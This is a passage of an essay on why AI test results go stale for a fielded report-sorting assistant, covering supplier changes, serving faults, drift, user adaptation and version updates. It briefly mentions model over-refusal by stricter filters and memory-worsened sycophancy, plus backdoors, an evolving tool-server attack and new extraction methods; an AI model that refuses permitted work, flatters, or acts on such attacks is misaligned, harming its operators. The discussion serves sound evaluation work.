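A more ordinary case from 2026 is probably closer to what a headquarters would face. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant. On April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, normally, no more than 100 in a final response. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and it withdrew the instruction on April 20. On March 4, it had also lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering, a change it reversed on April 7.

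Neither change altered the weights or affected customers who used the same models through the API. A package that lists only "Claude Opus 4.6" therefore leaves out something the results depend on. The headquarters would also have had difficulty detecting a drop of this size. Three percentage points would mean about 26 misses among 200 urgent reports instead of 20, a difference that can arise by chance.

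### New tools, data and filters

Many systems look things up before they answer, and what they find becomes part of their input. Soon after the July incident, people asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, and it answered "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the incident. xAI edited the prompt in response. New search results had been enough to produce that answer without any change to the model.

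Tools can change in the same way. Many systems connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. *MCPShield* (2026) proposes a defense for these systems. It accounts for tool servers that behave well at first and later change their descriptions or behavior, and it periodically compares a server's recent behavior with an earlier baseline. It doesn't treat a change alone as malicious, which is sensible because most updates to a map service or search tool are harmless, though even a harmless update can alter the assistant's answers.

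Suppliers also filter out dangerous requests and responses. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists safety policies among the things a supplier can change without changing the address customers send their requests to. After such a change, the system may start refusing work it used to do.

A model's refusals may be concentrated on a few topics. In Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a Claude Opus model had to classify 23,035 written answers to moral dilemmas. It refused 294 of them, or 1.3%, and every refusal concerned one of two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. A GPT model that received the same answers refused none. At the headquarters, a stricter filter against chemical weapons might also block reports of gas leaks. If 12 of the 180 urgent reports the assistant caught in January were about toxic chemicals, and the software files any report without an answer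 as routine, misses would rise from 20 to 32.

### Faults in the serving software

Users reach a model's weights through software that receives requests, sends them to a server and turns the model's probabilities into text. In August and September 2025, three faults in this software made Claude's responses worse at times, and Anthropic took weeks to resolve them.

The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers made it more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The second fault, which began on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared when Anthropic removed the December workaround, believing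 it had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token.

The misrouting would have been hard to see in test scores. If the assistant missed 10% of urgent reports on the right servers and 30% on the wrong ones, its overall miss rate would have been about 10.2% at first and 13.2% in the worst hour. Both figures are inside the margin of error of the January test. The fault also fell unevenly on users, which an average doesn't show. Once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, it was likely to send that user's follow-up requests there too, so a few customers got poor service for long stretches while most noticed nothing. Exposure also varied by platform. At its peak, the misrouting reached only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and the other two faults didn't affect outside platforms.

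Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, and they would presumably have access to even fewer conversations from a military headquarters.

Most ordinary tests could not have caught another fault, introduced in Claude Code in March 2026. Anthropic wanted the software to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every later turn as well, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing. A test that opens a new session for each question would never have triggered the bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour.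 Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, 15 days after introducing it.

### Changes before the system is fielded

Outside evaluators often receive a model before the supplier has finished it, as METR and AISI did with Claude Mythos 5.2. Between the test and the release, the supplier can train the model further, add safeguards or write a new system prompt.

If the supplier retrains the model after the test but before release, the results are already stale on the day of release. When a supplier gives evaluators a version with its safeguards switched off to measure what the model can do, the results may be good evidence of its abilities, but they never described how the public version behaves. An official needs to know which version the evaluators had and how it differed from the one on offer.

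A developer may also combine a model with the product around it for the first time at launch. Anthropic shipped the 25-word instruction in Claude Code on April 16, the same day as Opus 4.7. Anyone who tested Opus 4.7 through the API the day before would have tested a configuration that Claude Code users never received. Anthropic's staff were partly in the same position, since many of them used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. Anthropic now plans to have more of them use the exact public version.

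A supplier can also replace the model while the package waits in the authorizing official's queue.

### Systems that learn in use

In all of these cases, there is a fixed model to test, even if somebody replaces it later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems that have no fixed model. Today's suppliers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. A system with continual learning would keep adjusting its weights as people used it, so after six months it would differ from the system the evaluators saw, even though nobody had issued an update.

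The essay's example is a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses a request for an attack tool, some users reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. The assistant gradually learns that a user who argues is usually legitimate, so it refuses less often. Its safety training has no special protection because it is stored in the same weights that this learning changes.

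The assistant that sorts reports could drift for a more ordinary reason. The duty staff read the urgent pile first, so they correct the 40 false alarms straight away. They find the 20 urgent reports it missed only later in the day, when they may not bother to log a correction. If the assistant learns from the corrections, it will mostly learn to mark fewer reports urgent. False alarms will decline, which will please the staff, but the number of missed reports will probably rise.

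In January 2026, the essay judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models, but memory is already common. A system with memory stores notes about its users or documents and adds them to later prompts without changing the weights. The essay treats this as a much milder problem, since an operator can delete a bad note but can't reliably remove one bad lesson from the weights. Memory is easier to repair, but the difference is smaller for test results, because a note in the prompt can change an answer just as an edited instruction can. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If testers start with an empty memory, their results may not hold for an assistant that has collected six months of notes.

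Testing a learning system more often helps less than one might expect, because the system keeps changing after each test and may learn from the tests themselves. The essay suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state, logging what it has learned, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe, but says that none of these methods is fully developed. When the changes come from memory, an operator can take the simpler approach of holding back new notes and releasing them in batches, so that there is a fixed version to test each time.

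### What pinning a version prevents

An operator can at least track its own changes. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to use version control for their models and suggests that they keep a way to return to earlier versions. Operators can also manage announced changes if someone is responsible for reading the announcements. Anthropic, for instance, told users within Claude Code about the lower reasoning default.

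Unannounced changes are harder to deal with, and a contract requiring the supplier to give notice would cover only some of them. It might have covered the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI made on purpose. It could not have covered the misrouted requests, because Anthropic didn't yet know about them, or the unauthorized edit to Grok. None of these incidents lasted much more than six weeks, so an annual check could easily have missed them all.

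The usual precaution is version pinning, in which the operator requests a specific dated version, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", instead of a general product name that the supplier can point at a new model. A customer who had pinned the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have kept it when the June version arrived. But pinning controls only which model the supplier runs. The supplier can still change its filters and serving software, and the 2025 serving faults degraded Claude models without anyone changing their weights.

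Some evidence suggests that even dated versions of a model change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked a dated version of GPT-4.1 to act as a venture capital investor on September 14, 2025, and again exactly a year later. Each time, the model received 5,400 requests about one start-up, which varied only in the founder's name, gender and university. The prompts used on the two dates were identical to the last byte. The advantage of having attended an elite university shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Taken together, the effects of nine characteristics differed significantly between the two dates (p = 0.005), while a repeat five weeks later detected no change.

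This is decent evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what. None of the nine effects had changed significantly on its own under Facchini's strictest test. The 2025 records also don't show which model answered, so Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it. The distinction makes little difference to a customer with an old test result.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more dramatic change in a dated version of GPT-4o. It measured how strongly the model's judgments influenced the preferences of other AI agents. The effect was strong in May 2026, but an identical experiment in June gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers had checked the procedure and the model's identifier, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. They may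 be right, but a fault in the software that ran the experiment could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

Pinning also ends when the supplier retires the version. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Mistral and Google had shut theirs down around the start of June 2026, and the company hosting the DeepSeek model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Retirement doesn't always produce an error message. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented the switch, but a customer's software would have kept requesting 3.7 and receiving answers from 3.8.

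The successor may differ in ways that the old test wasn't built to find. The older DeepSeek model favored founders from elite universities mainly by giving them more money. Its successor funded them much more often, but the gap in amounts shrank by about two-thirds. Someone who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had faded.

An organization can prevent a supplier from withdrawing or replacing its model by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers, but it then becomes responsible for the serving software and its faults. Otherwise, it depends on the notice the supplier gives before retiring a model. Facchini found that suppliers promise between zero and six months' notice, in documents they can edit at any time, and that they had missed the promised period in both cases that could be checked. The headquarters needed five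 months to get from its January test to a signature, and some programs have waited more than a year. To be sure of having an approved replacement, the headquarters would have to start testing one before the supplier announced that it was retiring the old model.

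## How results go out of date when the model stays the same

Suppose the headquarters avoids all of those changes by running an open-weight model on its own servers and leaving the weights, instructions, settings and serving software alone after January. If a unit resubmitted a January report in December, the assistant would almost certainly mark it the same way. Its test results can still go out of date, because by December the units may be writing about different things and the duty staff may be treating the assistant's answers differently.

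Rerunning the January test won't reveal this, because the same model will keep scoring about 90% on the same 1,000 reports.

### Three kinds of input drift

Input drift is a change over time in the mix of inputs a system receives, the share of cases in each class, or the rule that determines a case's correct class.

Suppose 160 of the 200 urgent reports in January were about equipment and 40 were about injuries. The assistant missed 8 of the equipment reports (5%) and 12 of the injury reports (30%), which gives the 20 misses in the table. In summer the units' work changes and the proportions reverse. Of the next 200 urgent reports, the assistant would miss 2 of the 40 about equipment and 48 of the 160 about injuries, or 50 altogether. Its overall miss rate would rise from 10% to 25%, even though its miss rate for each kind of report stayed the same.

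The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from the Air Force study, gives military examples. Landscapes in satellite images change slowly, dirt builds up on sensors, and an update to a sensor's software can alter the data a model receives. A model trained without data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold. (A summer test of that model was unrepresentative if a unit always meant to use it in winter, but became stale if the unit moved north afterwards.) The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists models' sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons testers struggle to generalize from particular tests.

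The share of reports in each class can change even if the reports within each class look the same as before. For example, urgent reports might make up a fifth of the total during a large exercise and far less once it ends.

A change in the right answers is harder to spot, because the reports may not look any different. Suppose the January test included 50 reports of drone sightings that the staff had labeled routine, and the assistant marked all 50 routine. After an attack in October, the commander orders the staff to treat every drone sighting as urgent. Under the new rule, the same 1,000 reports contain 250 urgent ones. The assistant still catches 180 of them, so its sensitivity is now 72%. Researchers call a change in the right answers concept drift, and usually call a change in the inputs data drift or dataset drift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*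 gives a medical example of each: new laboratory instruments shift the values a model receives (data drift), and new treatment guidelines change how those values relate to patients' outcomes (concept drift).

If *x* is a report and *y* is its correct label, the mix of inputs is P(*x*), the share of reports in each class is P(*y*), and the rule connecting them is P(*y* | *x*). They are related by

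P(*y*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible reports. A change in the mix or in the rule will therefore often change the share of urgent reports as well, and real cases tend to be mixtures. It is still useful to tell them apart, because they need different repairs. If the package breaks the January results down by subject, an analyst can recalculate the miss rate for a new mix without running the model again. After the commander's order, the staff would have to relabel the old reports, and the engineers would probably have to rewrite the assistant's instructions. A subject that never appeared in the test needs new testing.

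*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for small medical AI companies, describes concept drift that is sudden, gradual, cyclical or temporary. If the headquarters' work follows the seasons, results from a January test may describe the model's performance poorly in July but well again the following January.

### When urgent reports become rare

The 82% figure from January, the share of flagged reports that really are urgent, is the most fragile number in the package. Let *p* be the proportion of all reports that are urgent, *s* the assistant's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. Then:

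share of flagged reports that are urgent = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at 20%, *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. If urgent reports fall to 2% of the total, it becomes 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 reports and adds a crisis in which half of all reports are urgent.

| | 20% urgent (January) | 2% urgent | 50% urgent |
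|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 | 450 of 500 |
| Routine reports flagged | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 | 25 of 500 |
| All flagged reports | 220 | 67 | 475 |
| Share of flagged reports that are urgent | 82% | 27% | 95% |
| Share of the routine pile that is urgent | 2.6% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Reports sorted correctly | 94.0% | 94.9% | 92.5% |

The assistant hasn't got worse in the quiet period, but the duty staff would say it had, because nearly three flags in four are false alarms. It sorts a slightly higher proportion of reports correctly than before, because most are now routine and it handles routine reports well. An official who watched only overall accuracy would see an improvement.

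The crisis is more dangerous because the routine pile now contains 50 urgent reports instead of 20, and nobody has much chance to read it. The staff may still be happier with the assistant, because almost every flag is right.

If sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same when the share of urgent reports changes, the January evidence about them still applies, and anyone who knows the new share can calculate the other figures. But the two rates may change as well. An exercise might produce urgent reports that are easy to recognize, such as collisions, while the few that arrive in a quiet month are unusual cases that the assistant misses more often.

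### Instacart and Zillow

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, had a model that predicted whether a product would be on the shelf at a particular store. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the model's measured accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March 2020. Customers had begun stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese, but the model had learned from weeks of ordinary buying. This was mostly a change in the right answers, because a product that had nearly always been in stock on a Tuesday morning no longer was.

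(The case has since become a standard example, with some distortion. Brecker and colleagues describe the model as one that suggested replacements for missing products. In Vanian's account it predicted availability, and a low prediction prompted Instacart to ask the customer to choose a replacement.)

Instacart cut the training data from several weeks' worth to ten days' at most, to keep it recent, and had the model update its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%, still below where it began. Instacart later wrote on its company blog that its models need many observations to adapt to an abrupt change, so in the meantime staff can raise or lower the in-stock probability a product needs before customers see it as available.

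Instacart's delivery workers mark each item as found or not found, so the company learns whether a prediction was right soon after making it. A company that buys houses has to wait until it sells them to learn whether its predictions were right.

Zillow, a property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell, and used an algorithm to help set its offers. On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing the business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the observed error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over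 iBuyer fallout* (2021). In the previous quarter, the company had bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so it was making predictions about three times as fast as it could check them against sale prices.

Brecker and colleagues attribute the losses to an algorithm that Zillow hadn't adjusted to changing market conditions. That may be partly right, but investors who sued the company allege other causes. According to the court opinions that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court, the investors allege that Zillow, after falling behind its rivals, started a program called Project Ketchup, under which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, or $28,000 on a $400,000 house. They also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay, which left it with a backlog of unrenovated houses that it couldn't sell. If they are right, a good part of the loss came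 from people changing how the company used the algorithm, which is a change in the configuration and not input drift. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026) gave a trial date of September 2027.

Some evidence suggests that the market mattered too. A year later, Zillow's rival Opendoor wrote down $573 million. *One Year Later* (2022) calculates that this was nearly the same amount per home in stock as Zillow's loss. So a company that buys homes could lose this much without Project Ketchup, though that doesn't establish why Zillow did. Instacart is a much better example of a model that stopped matching its test results because the world had changed.

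### Clinical systems in use

Hospitals provide better evidence than either company because researchers there can keep a system fixed and measure it for a long time. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their decision thresholds. Two measures matter here, AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope should be 1. A lower slope means the model's risk estimates are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

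Each cell in the table gives the value before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| What the system predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

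The first two systems still ranked patients almost as well as before during their first six months, but their risk estimates had already become less accurate. If a ward acts on every patient above, say, a 20% risk, it will therefore act on too many or too few patients. The diagnostic system's drop in AUROC is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Kopanitsa found that worsening calibration had a much stronger link to missing and late data than to patients' demographics, for which the link was weak and inconsistent. Recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and form fields that depend on staff finishing their routine work were increasingly absent when the first two models made their predictions. These are associations at a single organization, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline, but they suggest a possible cause that an official might not think to check. The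 equivalent at the headquarters would be a change in office routine that sent reports to the assistant before anyone had filled in the location.

Developers usually validate a model on past records, which may be more complete than the records it gets on a busy ward. Some of the drop between validation and the first six months of use may therefore come from this difference rather than from the results going out of date. The further drop after six months is better evidence of drift, because both measurements come from live use.

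The threshold for acting on a model's scores can go out of date even when the model still ranks cases well. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used data from 2016 to choose the score above which the system would recall a woman for more tests. The system ranked mammograms as well as it had on the earlier data, with the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.98 both times. But after about two weeks it was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

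Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including a different mix of cases and newer scanners. In their older data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its older one. The human readers had also become better at not recalling healthy women. If an official approves a system because it does as well as a human reader, the evidence can go stale because the readers improve.

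None of this makes decline inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical review, calls it a potential risk and warns against misusing a much-quoted finding that 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time. We can't estimate how many tools in use will deteriorate from that figure, which comes from one experiment, or from Kopanitsa's four systems.

### What users do with the answers

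The headquarters decided in January that it could tolerate the assistant missing one urgent report in ten because the staff would read the routine pile later in the day. Suppose the staff at first find 19 of every 20 missed reports this way. The assistant does well, the staff come to trust it, and a year later they skim the pile and find only five of every 20. The share of urgent reports that nobody acts on has risen from 1 in 200 to 15 in 200. The assistant's sensitivity is still 90%, but the approval relied on a claim about the assistant and the staff together, and that claim is no longer true.

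Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people start ignoring a system that gives too many false alarms. The headquarters staff could easily develop alert fatigue in the quiet period, when 49 of every 67 flags are wrong, and they might still be ignoring flags when the next crisis comes.

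There is little evidence on how much this matters. Two of Kopanitsa's systems had records of whether clinicians acknowledged or overrode their outputs, and these responses had no clear link with calibration. But a click doesn't show whether the clinician thought about the alert, and calibration measures only the model's estimates, not what clinicians did with them.

Users can also change the data used to judge a system when they act on its output. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will count as a false alarm in the records. An alert that helps doctors prevent more cases may therefore appear less accurate.

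The units that write the reports will adapt too. Once they notice that any mention of casualties gets a report read quickly, some will mention casualties whenever they can, simply to get an answer and with no intent to attack the system. If 100 of the 800 routine reports mention casualties for this reason and the assistant flags all of them, its false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 17%, and the share of flagged reports that are urgent falls from 82% to 57%.

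People may also start using the assistant in ways nobody planned. A logistics officer might find that it can sort supply requests, or a commander might begin using its flags to decide which unit gets the only available helicopter. The January results still support the original claim about reports, but they never applied to these new uses. The authorization may seem to cover both because the software and the screen are the same.

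### Adversaries adapt

Unlike a change in the weather, an opponent looks for the cases where the system fails. The 10% miss rate is an average over a sample of past reports that nobody wrote to fool the assistant, so it sets no upper limit on the miss rate against an adversary. If an adversary works out what the 20 missed reports had in common, and can influence what the units see or write, the miss rate on the reports that matter most could be far higher than 10%.

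An adversary can make old test results stale without breaking into a network, by learning how a system behaves and then changing tactics. The effect is much the same as when a new subject appears in the reports. The National Academies point out that camouflage, concealment and deception can mislead a military model even when its cyber defenses are strong. A backdoor, by contrast, is already present when the model is tested. It is a weakness that someone plants in the training data, and it stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The study's committee thought it impossible in practice to test for every trigger, so a clean result never supported the claim that a model had no backdoor.

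The committee also expected attacks on AI to evolve as quickly as attacks on networks did in the early 2000s, with broader defenses coming later. If attacks do evolve that quickly, the list of attacks that testers tried will soon be incomplete. The committee warned that ordinary threats, such as software flaws and insiders, remain and often outweigh attacks specific to AI.

### New attacks and newly found abilities

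Suppose that in January the testers try 50 times to get the assistant to reveal information it should withhold, using every method they know, and fail every time. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is then about 6%. In October, researchers publish a new method, and it works on the same assistant in 30 of 50 attempts.

People can discover a model's abilities in the same way. The January testers might have concluded that the model couldn't work out a unit's location from a report with the place names removed. Ten months later, someone gives an identical copy of the model a map tool and asks it to reason through the terrain step by step, and it succeeds. Evaluators use the term elicitation for drawing out what a model can do. Better elicitation can overturn an old result even when the model's weights stay the same.

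One answer is that the January evidence was always incomplete. The weakness and the ability were both in the model on the day of the test, but the testers didn't find them. The 6% limit applied to attempts like theirs and didn't cover methods nobody had thought of. On this view, the October discovery, like the leaked test reports, corrects a mistake about the past.

The other answer is that the package's evidence was accurate in January and became stale later. An official accepts a risk, and that risk depends on what people know how to do. If nobody could get the information out in January, the headquarters was safer then than in November, when anyone could read the method.

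Whether the evidence expired or was incomplete from the start depends on the claim, as with the published phrase that made models mark a report routine. The evidence did support the claim that people using January's methods were unlikely to get the information, but that claim stopped being a useful guide to the risk in October. It never supported the claim that the assistant *can't* reveal the information. An official who thinks the evidence only expired will retest this one system with the new method, while one who thinks it was incomplete from the start will also ask which other systems the same testers cleared and how much an earlier failure to find something ever showed.

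Testers can make this easier by recording the methods they tried, the tools they gave the model and the time they spent. "No leaks in 50 attempts, by two people over three days, using methods published by January" is less reassuring than "secure", but an official who reads it in October can tell that the test didn't cover the new attack.

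## How stale model evidence differs from stale software evidence

New discoveries also undermine old evidence about ordinary software. A library that looked safe in January may turn out in October to have had a dangerous flaw all along. Software engineers have routines for dealing with this. The argument that these routines don't work for models has four premises.

1. When someone finds a new flaw in software, the owner can look up whether a system contains the flawed part. Nobody can look up a model's mistakes in this way.
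2. When software changes, engineers can read the change and work out what to retest. They can't read a change to a model's weights, and it may affect any answer.
3. A test result for an unchanged part of a program therefore carries over to the next version. A model's error rate carries over only if somebody makes a further assumption.
4. Broken software often produces an error message. A model that has got worse keeps producing answers that look normal.

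If all four are true, an official can update old software evidence with checks that take fairly little effort but has to replace old model evidence with new tests.

### Looking up new flaws

The lookup depends on a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the software's components. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries revised their guidance on what these inventories should contain. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for each component's name, producer, version and hash, and for a new inventory with every release. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

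Suppose the assistant's servers use version 2.3 of a logging library, and in October someone reports a flaw in that version, which is then listed in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A scanner at the headquarters matches the catalog entry to the inventory, and an engineer installs version 2.4. If a flawed library isn't in the inventory, the headquarters should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect its systems. Nobody has to repeat the January assessment, because the inventory is as accurate as before and only the catalog has changed.

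In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a similar list of minimum elements for AI systems. It adds the model's origins and known limitations, a hash of its weights, and details of its training data. If researchers publish an attack on a particular model, the headquarters could use an inventory with these elements to find out in minutes whether it runs that model. It would still have to test whether, and how often, the attack works against its own instructions and filters.

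The inventory is even less help with the miss rate. The G7 group's examples of operational performance include uptime, response time and the number of requests handled, but no error rate. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which covers inventories for models on the Hugging Face website, similarly describes them as supply-chain information and leaves behavior mainly to a separate document, the model card. This division is sensible because thousands of people use the same logging library, so an outsider can find its flaws and publish them for everyone, but an outsider cannot publish how often the assistant misses urgent reports at this headquarters.

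But software inventories are less reliable than the October example suggests. CISA lets suppliers leave out files that aren't code, which could arguably include prompts and weights, and its guidance doesn't cover how to check that an inventory is complete. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes scanners missing flaws because a version number was ambiguous or a dependency was absent from the inventory, and it recommends recording what the software loads when it runs. Whether a flaw is dangerous also depends on the product around it, so suppliers issue advisories telling customers which flaws they can ignore. And a scan finds only flaws that somebody has already published, so "no known vulnerabilities" is limited in much the same way as "no leaks in 50 attempts".

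When a new weakness is discovered in software or a model, an inventory shows who might be affected, but a model requires more work after that step.

### Reading a change

Suppose an engineer changes how the assistant's software reads dates. A comparison tool shows the four lines that changed, and another tool traces which parts of the program use them, perhaps the duty log and the search page. The engineer reruns only the tests for those two parts.

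Then the supplier releases a new version of the model, which has 8 billion weights. The engineer can compare the two files exactly and will probably find that most of the weights have changed slightly, but this won't show whether the model now handles injury reports differently. In its testing guidebook, the Department of Defense calls AI that follows human-written rules "just software", but warns that a learned model's parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of its inputs and outputs.

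Engineers might be able to predict which answers an update will make wrong without understanding the weights. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to do this for six pairs of open-weight models. They looked for signals that predict a "negative flip", an answer that was right under the old version and wrong under the new one. Some signals measured how confident a model was in its answer, and others measured how much the two versions' probabilities or internal states differed.

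How hard the old model found a question did not fully explain which answers broke after an update. Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and easier math, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder math and code. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one alone.

This is useful for deciding which answers a person should check, since some of the signals don't require the right answer. It can't replace dependency analysis, because an engineer can use a program's structure to rule out tests before running anything, while Sheng and Lu's signals are available only after a model has processed the case. The signals also require access to the model's internals, which suppliers of hosted models don't usually give.

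Large programs can also fail in unexpected places, far from the code that changed. A change to a shared library can break something that nobody knew depended on it. Anthropic's reviews and tests missed the Claude Code bug that made the model forgetful. In an old system with poor records, a careful engineer may retest everything, as they would for a new model.

So dependency analysis offers less protection than premise 2 implies, but the premise still applies to repairs. Once engineers have traced a software fault to particular lines of code, they can correct those lines and have some reason to expect the rest of the program to behave as before. If a new model starts missing reports about fuel, they generally can't find the responsible weights. They can rewrite the instructions or train the model further, but either may change its answers to other reports, so the repaired model needs its own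 broad test. Better tools for studying models' internals might narrow this gap, but for now it looks like a difference in kind.

### Carrying a result over to a new version

If the duty log passed its tests in January, and its code, inputs and servers are the same in July, it should pass again. An engineer can check whether any of these has changed without rerunning the tests. When a new model replaces an old one, the equivalent of the code has changed throughout.

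Let *e* be the old version's error rate, *g* the share of reports that the update fixes, and *b* the share that it breaks. Then:

new error rate = *e* − *g* + *b*

The January test estimates *e*, but it can't estimate *g* or *b* because it didn't include the new version. Even with 100,000 reports, the headquarters would know *e* very precisely but still know nothing about *b*. To apply the old result to the new version, somebody has to assume a limit on *b*, for example that the update breaks no more than one report in 100.

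The headquarters can check such an assumption by counting how often the old and new versions disagree, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Because the assistant has only two labels, exactly one version is wrong whenever they disagree, so the share of reports on which they disagree is *g* + *b*. If they disagree on 2% of reports, their error rates on the full set of reports can't differ by more than two percentage points. The check requires the old version or its saved answers, so once the supplier has retired the model, it is possible only if the answers were saved.

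This step is still necessary when the supplier says that the new model is better. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied a task similar to sorting reports. They had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model.

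On one set of passages, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut the share of exactly correct grades from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another that broke the judgment into a series of questions. Part of the drop may reflect a change in how strictly the model graded, since the correlation with human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. A headquarters that acted on the grades would have to deal with the drop whatever its cause.

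### The same score with different errors

In January the assistant made 60 errors, counting both missed reports and false alarms. Suppose the supplier replaces the model, and this time the headquarters repeats the test. The new version also makes 60 errors, but 35 of them are on reports that the old version sorted correctly.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 905 | 35 | 940 |
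| Old version wrong | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Both versions are 94% accurate. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same cases, compares the 35 new errors with the 35 corrected ones and shows no difference. The number of errors of each type could also stay the same. If 12 of the new errors are missed urgent reports and 23 are false alarms, and the corrected errors divide in the same way, both versions miss 20 urgent reports and wrongly flag 40 routine ones.

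Now suppose that after the January test the headquarters noticed that 12 of the 20 missed reports were about injuries, so it added a rule that sends any report mentioning an injury straight to the duty officer. With the old version, that left eight urgent reports in the routine pile. The new version sorts those 12 injury reports correctly but misses 12 reports about equipment that the old version caught. None of these mentions an injury, so the rule doesn't catch them. The assistant's score is unchanged, but 20 urgent reports are now left in the routine pile instead of eight.

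The headquarters can find this out only by comparing the two sets of answers report by report, which it can't do if it kept only the total of 60.

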